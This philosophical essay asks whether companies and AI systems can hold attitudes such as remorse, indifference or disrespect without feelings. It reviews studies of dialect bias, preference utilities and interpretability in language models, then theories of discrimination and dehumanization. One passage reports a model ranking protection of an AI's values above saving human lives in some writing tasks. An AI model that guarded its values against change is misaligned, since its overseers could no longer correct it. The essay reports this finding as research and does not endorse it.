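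Shoemaker thinks the confusion had a deeper source than the sign on the petrol station. People who angrily blame someone want something from their target, and he works out what it is by looking at when they stop being angry. Suppose you promised to help a friend move house and didn't turn up. You might admit your fault, apologise, pay for a van or promise to be more reliable. According to the psychological research he cites, sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than any of these. If your friend found out that you had apologised without remorse, they would probably take back their forgiveness.

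On this account, remorse is more than regret. You have to see what you did from your friend's point of view, feel something of what it was like for him to wait beside his boxes, and be pained by it. Shoemaker grants that companies can have a functional equivalent of guilt, since guilt moves people to repair things. But he denies that they can have an equivalent of remorse, because remorse requires the wrongdoer to see and feel the harm as the victim does, and its point isn't to make anyone act or to supply information.

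Björnsson objected to Shoemaker's view with an example. Suppose BP writes to everyone it harmed, shows that it understands their outrage, brings in independent experts, does all it reasonably can to repair the damage, and holds regular meetings about what it should have done differently. Suppose also that it isn't doing this to make people go away. Björnsson asks what remorse would add. Shoemaker replies that BP has now done everything a protester could demand, but that we might still wonder whether it was sincere. If BP were a person, we could still find out what it felt, but it has no feelings and we already know all its decisions and actions, so he thinks there is no fact about whether it was sincere.

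That seems hasty. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes that a company is sincere when it says or does something meant to express that it values a thing, and its valuing that thing, understood as a practical function, guides the statement or act. We could then investigate whether BP's professed concern for safety affected its budgets and drilling schedules or only its public statements. Two companies could differ in this respect even if they published the same letter.

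Shoemaker concedes that when we blame someone, we may want sincerity, and that painful rumination may just be the human way of signalling it. Frank, an economist whom he cites, argued that emotions commit people to values, to their short-term disadvantage, and that this makes others more willing to cooperate with them. A company could commit itself in a similar way by setting up a response to its own wrongdoing that started automatically, whatever the effect on its profits, and cost enough to convince people. In 2019, Shoemaker thought that no company had done this, but that one could.

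The concession makes feeling look less essential to remorse than his main argument suggests. Even so, the main argument identifies something Acme lacks. If Ann tells the bank what it was like to lose her flat, the bank can record it, believe it and act on it, but it can't feel pained by it. Whether she has reason to mind probably depends on what she wanted from the conversation.

### The people inside the company

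If a company can hold attitudes that it doesn't feel, then perhaps an AI system can too. List (2021) compares companies with AI systems, though mainly to discuss responsibility. Companies and some AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, and he tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. Their responsibility might have to be backed by assets or insurance so that anyone harmed could be paid. He sees consciousness as relevant to a different question, whether an AI system could ever have a stronger moral status, which he considers very hypothetical for now.

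An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a company, unlike the loan program, is full of people who feel things. Björnsson and Hess suggest that Acme could hire staff with an especially good practical understanding of guilt and responsibility, and rely on them to spot moral problems. One might be a biologist who raises the alarm because the sight of dead fish horrifies her. Acme itself would feel no horror, but without hers it might never have noticed the fish.

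The feelings of a company's members may also explain why we talk about companies as we do. Björnsson and Hess mention experiments by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), which indicate that people are somewhat willing to ascribe experiences as well as beliefs to companies, with large differences between cultures. But Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) offer evidence that someone who says Acme is furious may be talking about certain people who work there. If so, such talk gives little support to the idea of an unfelt attitude, because the speakers have somebody's feelings in mind.

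Suppose Acme replaces its employees one at a time with programs that follow the same policies. The biologist's replacement detects dead fish with a camera and reports them just as quickly. After the last employee leaves, Acme pollutes another river, and it investigates, apologises and pays as it did before. Acme still has guilt if its guilt lay in how its commitments shaped its behaviour. But if its guilt depended on having employees who can feel, it disappeared at some point during the replacements, and nobody outside the company could have told when.

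Björnsson and Hess's argument favours the first answer. They compare employees to events in a person's brain, which shape what she does but aren't agents whose guilt adds up to hers. They accept that a company's guilt will normally go deeper when its staff share it, but think it can be robust enough when they don't. Yet even employees who privately reject the accusation may carry out the clean-up because they fear losing their jobs or take pride in doing them well. Real companies therefore show that a group's attitude can differ from its members' feelings about the same matter, but not that an attitude can exist where nobody feels anything.

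### A moral agent with no experiences

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, tries to account for moral agency without feelings. She imagines philosophers and engineers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except consciousness. She means phenomenal consciousness, which covers every kind of experience, including seeing a square. This is broader than sentience, so if moral agency doesn't require consciousness, it doesn't require sentience either.

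Her method is to take four capacities that a moral agent needs and ask whether each requires experience:

- **Acting intentionally.** This takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these don't feel like anything. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country without experiencing it.
- **Having moral concepts.** The robot wouldn't know what pain feels like, but it could know that people want to avoid pain, how it changes what they do, and that causing it is bad.
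- **Responding to moral reasons.** The robot could notice that a short cut would injure a bystander, count this against taking it, and choose the longer route.
- **Understanding morality.** The robot could explain in its own words why something was wrong and apply the explanation to new cases.

The last is the hardest to defend. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that an agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it needn't have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that our own experience is often less useful for understanding suffering than we think. We can't imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. And a person who has only been sad shouldn't assume that she therefore understands depression.

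These examples don't fully answer Véliz. People who worry about octopuses have all felt pain themselves, and this may be how they know that pain matters in a creature so unlike them. Semler acknowledges that her examples involve conscious people and that her claim is partly speculative, since nobody has yet met an agent that understands morality without any conscious experience. She thinks her opponents now have to explain what conscious experience would add. Theories of responsibility that give emotions a central place, such as Shoemaker's, offer an explanation, and she doesn't expect to persuade their supporters.

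Even if she is right, being a moral agent is different from holding an attitude toward someone, since the dog that hates the postman isn't a moral agent. But her argument makes it easier to see how respect could exist without feeling. If the robot kept its promise to Ann because it had promised, listened to her objections and changed its conduct when she was right, it would be responding to her claims on it for the right sort of reason. The manager who read his staff's letters felt warmly toward them but didn't respect them, so it is hard to see what a warm feeling would add to the robot's respect.

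Love is different. Semler says her robot could want other people to be well off, and might even have more desires about them than about itself, because getting what it wanted for itself would give it no pleasure. But she grants that it wouldn't care about them in the sense of imagining how they felt and being moved by that. Many people would say that kind of care is a large part of what they want when they hope someone loves them.

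### Loving a robot and being loved by one

Feelings also come up in a separate debate about the attitudes people may hold toward machines. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of attitudes such as love, and so of moral concern, even if it wasn't conscious. This would not make the AI capable of loving anyone. A widow, for example, can fittingly love her dead husband, although he no longer holds any attitude toward her.

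Resentment connects the two questions more closely. On Strawson's account, it responds to the ill will or indifference that someone has shown, so if Ann's resentment of the loan program is fitting, the program must have shown her one or the other. Michael McKenna goes further. As Shoemaker reports, McKenna thinks we can aptly resent only those who can hold that attitude themselves, because nobody else could recognise the demand we make in resenting them and answer it properly.

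The inference doesn't work in the other direction, because an agent can be the wrong target for resentment and still have an attitude toward its victims. Shoemaker holds that psychopaths may be cruel, and deserve our disdain, even if their lack of empathy makes anger at them inappropriate. He does think they enjoy hurting people, so they aren't an example of cruelty without feeling. But similarly, even if Ann has no good reason to resent the program, it may still be indifferent to her.

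## Whether language models have stable dispositions toward people

Even on the weak view, a system holds an attitude toward people only if it has the relevant disposition across many situations. The loan program would keep Ann waiting in all sorts of situations because we described it that way, but a real system has to be tested. Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots.

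### One message in two dialects

Linguists have used the matched guise technique since 1960 to find out what people think of a group without asking them directly. People listen to the same passage in two dialects and judge what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique for language models. They showed models tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar, or in standard American English, and asked for predictions about the writer. The tweets were the only clue to the writer's race. In one set of tests, the standard tweets were translations of the African American English ones, so each pair differed only in dialect.

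Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* reports that the models included OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* that the models used words like "brilliant" and "ambitious" when asked about Black people, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when given Black dialect alone.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points out that the gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training seems to have improved what the models wrote about Black people, but not how they judged people who wrote in the dialect. This resembles the case of Juliet, the professor whose quick judgements didn't match her sincere opinions.

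Those models are old now, but the dialect result has held up. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. A negative gap means a lower rating for texts in African American English:

| Rating | Average gap | Models with a statistically significant gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
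| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireability | −0.305 | 14 of 19 |
| Intelligence | −0.179 | 11 of 19 |

The size of the bias depends on the format. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared two tweets than when they rated each one separately. The favourable answers to direct questions have proved less reliable. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same method and found that every model also associated less favourable traits with African Americans when the prompt named the group.

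So there is a fairly stable disposition here, but it is less clear that it is directed toward people. A careers adviser who warns Ann that employers will mark her down for her accent isn't the one marking her down, and a model that rates a tweet as unprofessional may likewise be predicting how others would see it. The gaps are largest for tone and education, and smaller for hireability and intelligence, which have more to do with what the writer deserves. But if a company used these ratings to decide whom to interview, speakers of the dialect would repeatedly lose out, and on the weak view, that treatment is what counts.

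### Choosing between lives

A more ambitious approach is to try to measure how much a model values different people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or saving a child from a terminal illness, and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers typically repeated each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

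They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion wins. The difference between two such utilities also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

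where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model picks x about 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, the square root would be 2, and the figure would fall to Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

No set of utilities could fit a model's choices well if they were often cyclic, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were cyclic. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

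They also asked about different numbers of lives from different countries. The utility of saving N people from a country was roughly a ln(N) + b, and they used these curves to work out exchange rates between lives. For GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life.

A rate of ten to one can reflect either a strong preference or a very weak one, so these rates may not show the extreme contempt they suggest. Suppose the curves for the two countries have the same slope, a. Then N American lives are worth one Japanese life when a ln(N) equals the gap between the two values of b. If a is 1, a rate of ten requires a gap of ln(10), or about 2.3. If a is 0.1, so that extra lives add little utility, a gap of 0.23 is enough. With both variances at 0.5, a model choosing between one life from each country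 would save the Japanese person about 99% of the time in the first case, but only about 59% in the second. To know how strongly a model favours one group, we need the choice probabilities as well as the exchange rate.

### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities only because it had no way to decline. They had the model compare people from every pair of 11 countries, using two answer scales. The four-point scale required it to favour one country's people, and a hierarchy appeared, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

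*Utility Engineering* had already partly answered this criticism. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when the models have no clear preference, GPT-4o often answers "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answers "B", whichever outcome comes first. They interpret this as how the models express indifference in a forced choice. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict the models' other choices better. If GPT-4o had no preference between nationalities, the averaging should have flattened the ranking.

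A manager might say that a male and a female applicant are equally good, yet take the man whenever she has to choose. She may be sincere in saying she has no preference, but she is disposed to prefer men. Similarly, GPT-4o was disposed both to treat lives as equal when it had that option and to rank them when it didn't. But if the ranking only breaks ties, it may matter little in practice. A program sending out ambulances could usually choose on other grounds, such as which patient is closer or more badly hurt.

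Other changes also affected the answers. Khan and colleagues had five models judge job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Telling the model that it was a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions they tested. Asking it to explain its reasoning first also significantly changed its preferences on three of the six.

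### When the task changes

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their rankings were stable. They translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted the questions into long software logs, and the utilities hardly changed. But none of these edits gave the model a different reason for choosing.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. Five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries, choosing, for example, which has cooler people. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly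 the model picks its words.

A second experiment used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The models' broad ranking of the outcomes was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. For example, all the models tended to rank saving lives above receiving money. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life could nearly double depending on what it was writing. The experiment also compared preventing a change to an AI's values with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked protecting the AI's values higher for six of the regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

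People's choices also depend on the task. An editor might pick a story about France because her readers like France, so her choice doesn't show what she thinks of the French. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only the models' predictions of what users expected. Either way, a ranking from one setting is poor evidence of how a model would treat the same people in another.

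Trying to influence a model's choice can also move it in the opposite direction. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a choice between helping a wealthier area and one with public housing. Without any prompting either way, the model chose the public-housing area 86% of the time. A survey result favouring the wealthier area lowered this to 52%, but a matching result favouring the public-housing area also lowered it, to 67%. The second drop is a reason to doubt that the 86% reflects concern for poorer people, because such concern shouldn't weaken when a survey supports it.

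### Would a model work harder for the people it ranks higher?

If a model really valued some people more, we might expect it to try harder when their lives depended on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

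The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a named country, if the work won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. A panel of three other language models chose the better version without being told which outcome each was written for.

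The versions written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the models could do better work, since urging them to try hard produced the better version 76.8% of the time. Work for a harmful cause won 40.5% of the time against work for no stated cause.

On the desire-based account that Altehenger and colleagues use, caring about something means wanting it, so this is evidence that the models don't care about the people they rank highly. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake, but equal effort needn't show indifference, since a conscientious translator might do her best whoever benefits. We can also infer little from the experiment about how the models would divide help between two groups.

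However, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives it. A study by Slama and colleagues, summarised by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to questions with their play in economic games. Whether the answers predicted how much a partner would end up with depended on the game and the model. A ranking of people may influence some kinds of conduct and not others, so researchers have to check each kind separately.

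### The model, the character or the prompt

The weak view's definition attributes the disposition to some S, but it isn't obvious what S is for a language model. S could be the trained model, which consists of billions of fixed numbers called weights. It could be a character the model plays, such as a friendly assistant. Or it could be the model together with a particular prompt, such as a bank's instructions for handling complaints.

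In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B that it was one American politician or another and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, although the model's weights were the same throughout. Attributing every character's preferences to the trained model would be like blaming an actor for the contempt of every villain he had played, and it would mean that the model held many contradictory attitudes.

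Suppose two banks use the same model to answer complaints. One bank prompts it to settle genuine complaints quickly, and the other prompts it to keep costs down. The first system refunds Ann's fees, and the second keeps asking her for documents. It seems most natural to say that the two systems have different dispositions toward Ann, and that the trained model has only the capacity for both. If both systems also took customers who wrote in African American English less seriously, although neither prompt mentioned dialect, that disposition would belong to the trained model.

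In general, we could attribute a disposition to whatever has to stay the same for the disposition to persist. So a prompt that stays in place for years could be part of S, unlike one that the bank rewrites every morning. This rule won't settle every case, since a character can persist through many changes of prompt and then disappear after one odd request.

### Looking inside

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) proposes looking for attitudes in a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. Researchers can already find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts, such as "humans". But a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition doesn't show what attitude the system has toward it. In one of Chalmers's examples, which would fit Ann's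 bank, a system may believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or it may have this as a goal.

His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of what a system takes to be true, how confident it is and what its goals are. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He distinguishes active attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its current activity, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. The log could leave out most standing attitudes, because there may be infinitely many of them.

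Chalmers avoids the dispute about minds by defining "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. By this definition, even a thermostat can have the goal that the room be at 70 degrees. We could then ask what the loan program represents about Ann without first deciding whether it thinks.

Theories of what an internal state represents mostly rely on evidence about what normally causes the state and what effects it has. Researchers look for evidence about causes by training a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from a model's activity. Probes on a network that played the board game Othello identified which squares held black pieces. To study effects, the researchers changed the activity so that a black piece registered as white, and the network made moves that suited a white piece.

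Chalmers thinks current methods are much better at finding something like beliefs than goals. To train a probe, researchers need to know the right answers in advance, which is easy for an Othello board but not for a system's goals. Mazeika and colleagues did train probes to read the utility of an outcome from a model's activity, and in large models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But we can't tell whether the model uses that activity to choose without changing it and seeing whether the choices change too. The reasoning that some models write out often misstates the real reasons for an answer, though reading it seems easier than training probes.

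A thought log would list claims and goals about Ann, but if Grzankowski is right, an attitude toward her such as contempt is not just a set of those. Chalmers is willing to include attitudes to objects, such as worship, though he admits this stretches the term. Perhaps contempt would appear in the log as a pattern, such as the model always giving Ann's statements lower confidence than the same statements from Beth.

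### Changing an emotion and watching the treatment

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it is dealing with someone. *Social Priors* (2026) studies how descriptions of AI users affect how far language models trust and cooperate. In one experiment, the researchers recorded the activity in Qwen3-32B as it processed text that people had labelled by emotion. For each of six classes of emotion, they subtracted the average activity for the other five from the average for that class. They then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity, a technique called steering. This changed how much the model transferred in decisions about trust, and stronger steering had a larger effect.

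The experiment doesn't show that the model trusted people less because it was afraid or angry. The patterns came from labelled text, and the researchers caution that they haven't shown that each pattern is specific to one emotion in the trust decisions. The patterns also didn't explain the paper's original finding, that training had changed how much the models trusted people.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model may represent fear because a character in a story is afraid, or because the user is. Steering that representation will change the text, since the model uses it to predict what comes next, but that doesn't make the fear the model's own. The paper suggests looking for states that track the system's own history, not just ideas about emotion learned from human writing. To test for an attitude toward Ann, we might check whether a state changes after she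 has complained three times, and whether it then affects how the system handles her next call.

On the weak and functional views, the state needn't be an emotion, so researchers could also look for one that makes a model take some people less seriously. Dialect would be a good place to look, because models respond to it so consistently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) already uses steering to try to reduce dialect bias.

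### What would count for and against

Suppose researchers suspect that a bank's language model despises people from Ann's district. The table below lists some things they could vary and what the results would suggest.

| What they vary | Evidence for a stable attitude | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording, order and answer format | People from the district do worse every time, even when the model can answer "no preference" | The gap disappears or changes direction |
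| The task | The model also keeps them waiting longer and doubts their word | It ranks them lower in a questionnaire but treats them the same |
| What the model knows about the person | Ann's honesty and needs count for less than Beth's | The gap closes once the model sees Ann's repayment record |
| The prompt | The treatment survives new instructions that have nothing to do with the district | It appears only under one instruction |
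| An internal state | Changing the state alters how the model treats these people across tasks, and little else | The change affects all its answers equally, or only their tone |

A model that does badly in one row may still have the attitude. The clerk who was polite while his manager watched still despised Ann, and training may likewise restrain a model's answers to direct questions about race without affecting its other judgements. But if researchers can explain away every failure like this, no result could count against the attitude. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their experiments in advance, as many social scientists do. Researchers could also list the conditions they would treat as interference, and count it against the attitude if the gap disappears under any others.

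## What moral difference an attitude without a mind would make

Suppose researchers run these tests and conclude that the bank's system really is indifferent to people from Ann's district. Ann already knew that it left her on hold and closed her complaints unread. The bank would learn that correcting a faulty table won't solve the problem. It is less clear that the system's indifference makes what happened to Ann any worse. Discrimination, dehumanization and friendship are good test cases, because philosophers often define them partly by the attitude behind them.

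### Discrimination and disrespect

*No Disrespect* (Thomsen 2023) uses "discriminate" to mean treating people differently from others, to their disadvantage, because they have some property. This doesn't require ill will, and the property needn't be race or sex, so even the original loan program discriminated against people with Ann's address. That doesn't show that it wronged them, because discrimination in this sense can be permissible, as when a hospital hires only qualified surgeons.

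The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued that discrimination is wrong when someone mistakenly judges a person to have lower moral worth and treats her accordingly, however small the effects. He has since given up this view. On his earlier view, the clerk wrongs Ann if he refuses her because he thinks she matters less than other people. A program that makes no judgements about anyone's moral worth can't wrong her in that way. It may rate her as a bad risk, but that isn't a judgement of her worth as a person.

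Benjamin Eidelson's account requires less of the discriminator. He holds that respecting people as equals means valuing their interests equally, unless there is a good reason to discount someone's. In his view, a person can fail to do this without malice or false beliefs. Thomsen gives the example of Friedrich Wilhelm, who correctly believes that women are men's equals but is so ashamed of his sexuality that he loathes and fears women, and often ignores their claims when he acts.

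A false belief needn't make an act disrespectful. Suppose two people treat a group the same way for the same statistical reasons, but one of them also believes, falsely, that its members matter less. If that belief has no effect on what she does, it would be strange to say that only she disrespects them.

Thomsen concludes that, on the best version of the account, discrimination is disrespectful when the agent gives less weight in her decision to reasons that come from the other person's moral status. For simplicity, he considers only reasons to do with people's interests. This account is close to the functional view of indifference, so a program that forms no intentions might be able to disrespect someone in this sense.

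### Less weight than what?

Suppose the interests of groups B and D matter equally, but two employers favour B when they hire. One undervalues D's interests and values B's correctly, while the other values D's correctly and greatly overvalues B's. Both employers seem equally disrespectful to D, so we can't judge whether an employer disrespects D just by asking whether it undervalues D's interests.

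We also can't just ask whether someone gives one party more weight than another. Firefighters who can carry either a baby or a caged parrot out of a burning house will save the baby. If babies have a higher moral status than parrots, as Thomsen assumes, the firefighters don't disrespect the parrots by doing so. He therefore proposes comparing ratios:

weight the agent gives to someone's interests / weight those interests actually have.

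Discrimination is disrespectful if this ratio is lower for the party it disadvantages than for the party it favours. The table applies this test with invented numbers and adds the expanded loan program.

| Decision-maker | Ratio for the disadvantaged party | Ratio for the favoured party | Disrespectful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer who undervalues D | 5/10 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1 | Yes |
| Employer who overvalues B | 10/10 = 1 | 20/10 = 2 | Yes |
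| Firefighters | 1/1 = 1 | 100/100 = 1 | No |
| Expanded loan program | 0/10 = 0 | 0/10 = 0 | No |

Surprisingly, the loan program's discrimination against Ann doesn't count as disrespectful on this account. The program answers Beth's calls quickly only because she might move her money, so it is equally indifferent to both women's interests. Eidelson's emphasis on valuing people's interests equally seems to have the same implication. The fraud program could fail the test, because it rated a wrongful freeze as less bad for Ann than for Beth, but only if those ratings represented the women's interests. So this kind of account can condemn a program that gives some people's interests more weight than others', but it has trouble condemning one that gives no weight to anyone's.

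### Short trousers

Deborah Hellman holds that "discrimination is wrong when it demeans", and that the social context determines whether it does, regardless of what goes on in the discriminator's mind. In her example, taken from Nelson Mandela's autobiography, South African prisons under apartheid made black prisoners wear short trousers and gave white and Asian prisoners long ones. Shorts suited the climate, but in the English upper-class tradition small boys wore them, so the rule treated grown men as children.

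Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, argues that this account suits algorithms especially well. Hellman doesn't require an intention to demean anyone, and Reinhardt takes algorithms to have no intentions. A learning system may also combine harmless-looking data into a demeaning pattern that even its developers didn't plan. Researchers call this emergent discrimination. Hellman also doesn't require the victims to feel demeaned. This matters in Ann's case because she may never find out that the bank doesn't ask people in Beth's district for the same papers.

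Whether the request for papers demeans her would depend on factors such as whether officials have long treated people from her district as cheats, not on the program's internal states or even its dispositions. If for one afternoon a computer fault made the bank's letters address adults from the district as children, the letters might demean them without showing any lasting stance toward them. An act can be disrespectful even if the machine that performs it has no attitude, as with Sparrow's suggestion that robot weapons are insulting by convention.

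Reinhardt thinks Hellman doesn't fully explain why demeaning people is wrong, and turns to Immanuel Kant. Kant's duty to respect others requires us not to act in ways that deny their dignity, but it doesn't require us to feel anything. Reinhardt also thinks an act can demean someone without treating her worse than anyone else. The shorts would have demeaned the black prisoners even if the white prisoners had not received long trousers. By that standard, the loan program could fail to respect both Ann and Beth, which avoids the surprising result in the table. But somebody has to bear the duty, and Reinhardt leaves open whether it can apply to technology or whether people who notice the disrespect must respond to it.

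### The case for dropping disrespect

On the harm-based account, discrimination is bad to the extent that it harms people, for instance by offending or stigmatising them or putting them at an unfair disadvantage. Ann's lost loan and her hour on hold count as harms whoever or whatever caused them. Those who stress disrespect mostly accept that harm matters too, so a program's lack of an attitude doesn't excuse the harm it does her. The two sides disagree about whether disrespect makes discrimination worse apart from the harm.

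Thomsen argues against the strong claim that disrespect is itself a reason not to perform an action. He distinguishes it from the weaker claim that disrespect reflects badly on the agent or makes her liable to blame. The weaker claim is very plausible, which makes it hard to find evidence for the strong one. When a disrespectful refusal seems worse to us than a respectful one, we may just think worse of the person who refused.

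He also defends an argument by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If a feature makes actions wrong, then adding it to an action, with everything else equal, should make the action seem worse.
2. In some cases, adding disrespect to discrimination doesn't make it seem worse.
3. So disrespect isn't what makes discrimination wrong.

In one of Lippert-Rasmussen's cases, two scientists perform painful experiments on animals for a small human benefit. Suppose animals matter as much as people do. One scientist has good grounds for thinking they matter less, and the other correctly thinks they matter equally. On Alexander's account, only the mistaken scientist treats the animals disrespectfully, but the other seems to act at least as badly.

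Eidelson replies that both scientists fail to give the animals' interests proper weight, and that the better-informed one also shows contempt. Lippert-Rasmussen answers with a case in which contempt seems to make no moral difference. Red and White both perform painful experiments on people, mainly to conform. Both believe, falsely but with good grounds, that Yorks matter less than Lancasters. Red experiments only on Yorks, while White experiments only on Lancasters, even though she believes they matter more. White shows contempt in Eidelson's sense and Red does not, but it is unclear that White's experiments are any worse.

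Thomsen also imagines two researchers who test a possible cure on rats when they could permissibly have used human volunteers. He assumes that rats have a lower moral status than people. One researcher gives the rats' interests less weight than even that status warrants, and the other does not. Their choices seem equally acceptable, though we may think less of the first researcher.

A defender can use one of Thomsen's own points against this example. He denied that a belief can make an act disrespectful when it has no effect on what the agent does. The researcher's discounting may have no effect either, since her colleague chose the rats without it. A better test would be a case where discounting someone's interests changes the decision. But that person will usually be harmed too, which makes it hard to tell whether we object to the harm or to the disrespect.

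Thomsen's other objection is that disrespect-based accounts condemn some people who do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Suppose the clerk gives Ann's interests little weight because of where she lives, but lends her the money anyway because her income is so high. It would be odd to say that his disrespect counted against making the loan.

If Thomsen is right, learning that the program is indifferent to Ann doesn't give her a further complaint about what it did. It could still justify blame in the attributability sense, if a program can have a character to criticise. Ann may object that both the clerk's refusal and his contempt bothered her. The weaker claim can explain much of why the contempt bothered her, because learning of it gave her a reason to think badly of him.

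### Regarding someone as less than human

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. On the harms-based approach, to dehumanize someone is to treat her in a way that harms her humanity. On the psychological approach, it is to think of her as less than human.

Mikkola's harms-based account defines dehumanization as an indefensible setback to a legitimate human interest that also damages the realisation or acknowledgement of the person's value. These interests include staying alive, keeping friends and setting one's own plan for life. A white lie usually doesn't qualify. The definition doesn't require whatever causes the setback to think anything about the person, so a program's conduct might qualify. For example, if a program locks Ann out of her account for months without explanation and she loses her home, it sets back her plans in a way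 that makes them seem not to count.

Other harms-based accounts are harder to apply. Killmister describes one form of dehumanization as actions intended to undermine a rule about who counts as human. A program without intentions couldn't dehumanize people in this way, though its treatment of them might still erode their standing.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith objects that the harms-based approach confuses dehumanization with the harm it causes. On Smith's own psychological account, dehumanizers believe that their victims have a subhuman essence, which the victims inherited and can't lose. Dehumanizers may hold contradictory beliefs about their victims, because they can't help seeing that the victims look human. A program without beliefs about essences can't dehumanize anyone in this way.

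Psychologists more often study dehumanization that comes in degrees. Haslam and colleagues distinguish an animalistic form, in which we see people as lacking qualities such as rationality and refinement, from a mechanistic form, in which we see them as lacking warmth and emotional depth. Gray and colleagues focus on whether we think of people as less able to plan or less able to feel. These accounts require someone to perceive or think of others in a certain way, so on an ordinary reading they too exclude an agent without a mind.

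Classifying someone as non-human is a poor test of "regarding her as less than human", though the phrase could be read that weakly. The bank's program with the faulty table fails to classify Ann as human because it takes her calls for recorded messages. But this is only a mistake, like hanging up on a stranger because you took her voice for a recording. The indifferent program correctly identifies Ann as a customer and ignores her anyway.

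De Ruiter's account suggests a better weak reading. It says, roughly, that we dehumanize someone when we fail to recognise her capacity for experience as a reason against mistreating her. If the program has a record that Ann is in distress and gives it no weight, we might say it fails in this way. But the counter Ann leans on also fails in this way, so we would have to add that the agent must represent her and respond to some facts about her. Dehumanizing Ann then amounts to little more than being indifferent to her, and critics can fairly object that the standard examples, such as Nazi antisemitism, involve much more.

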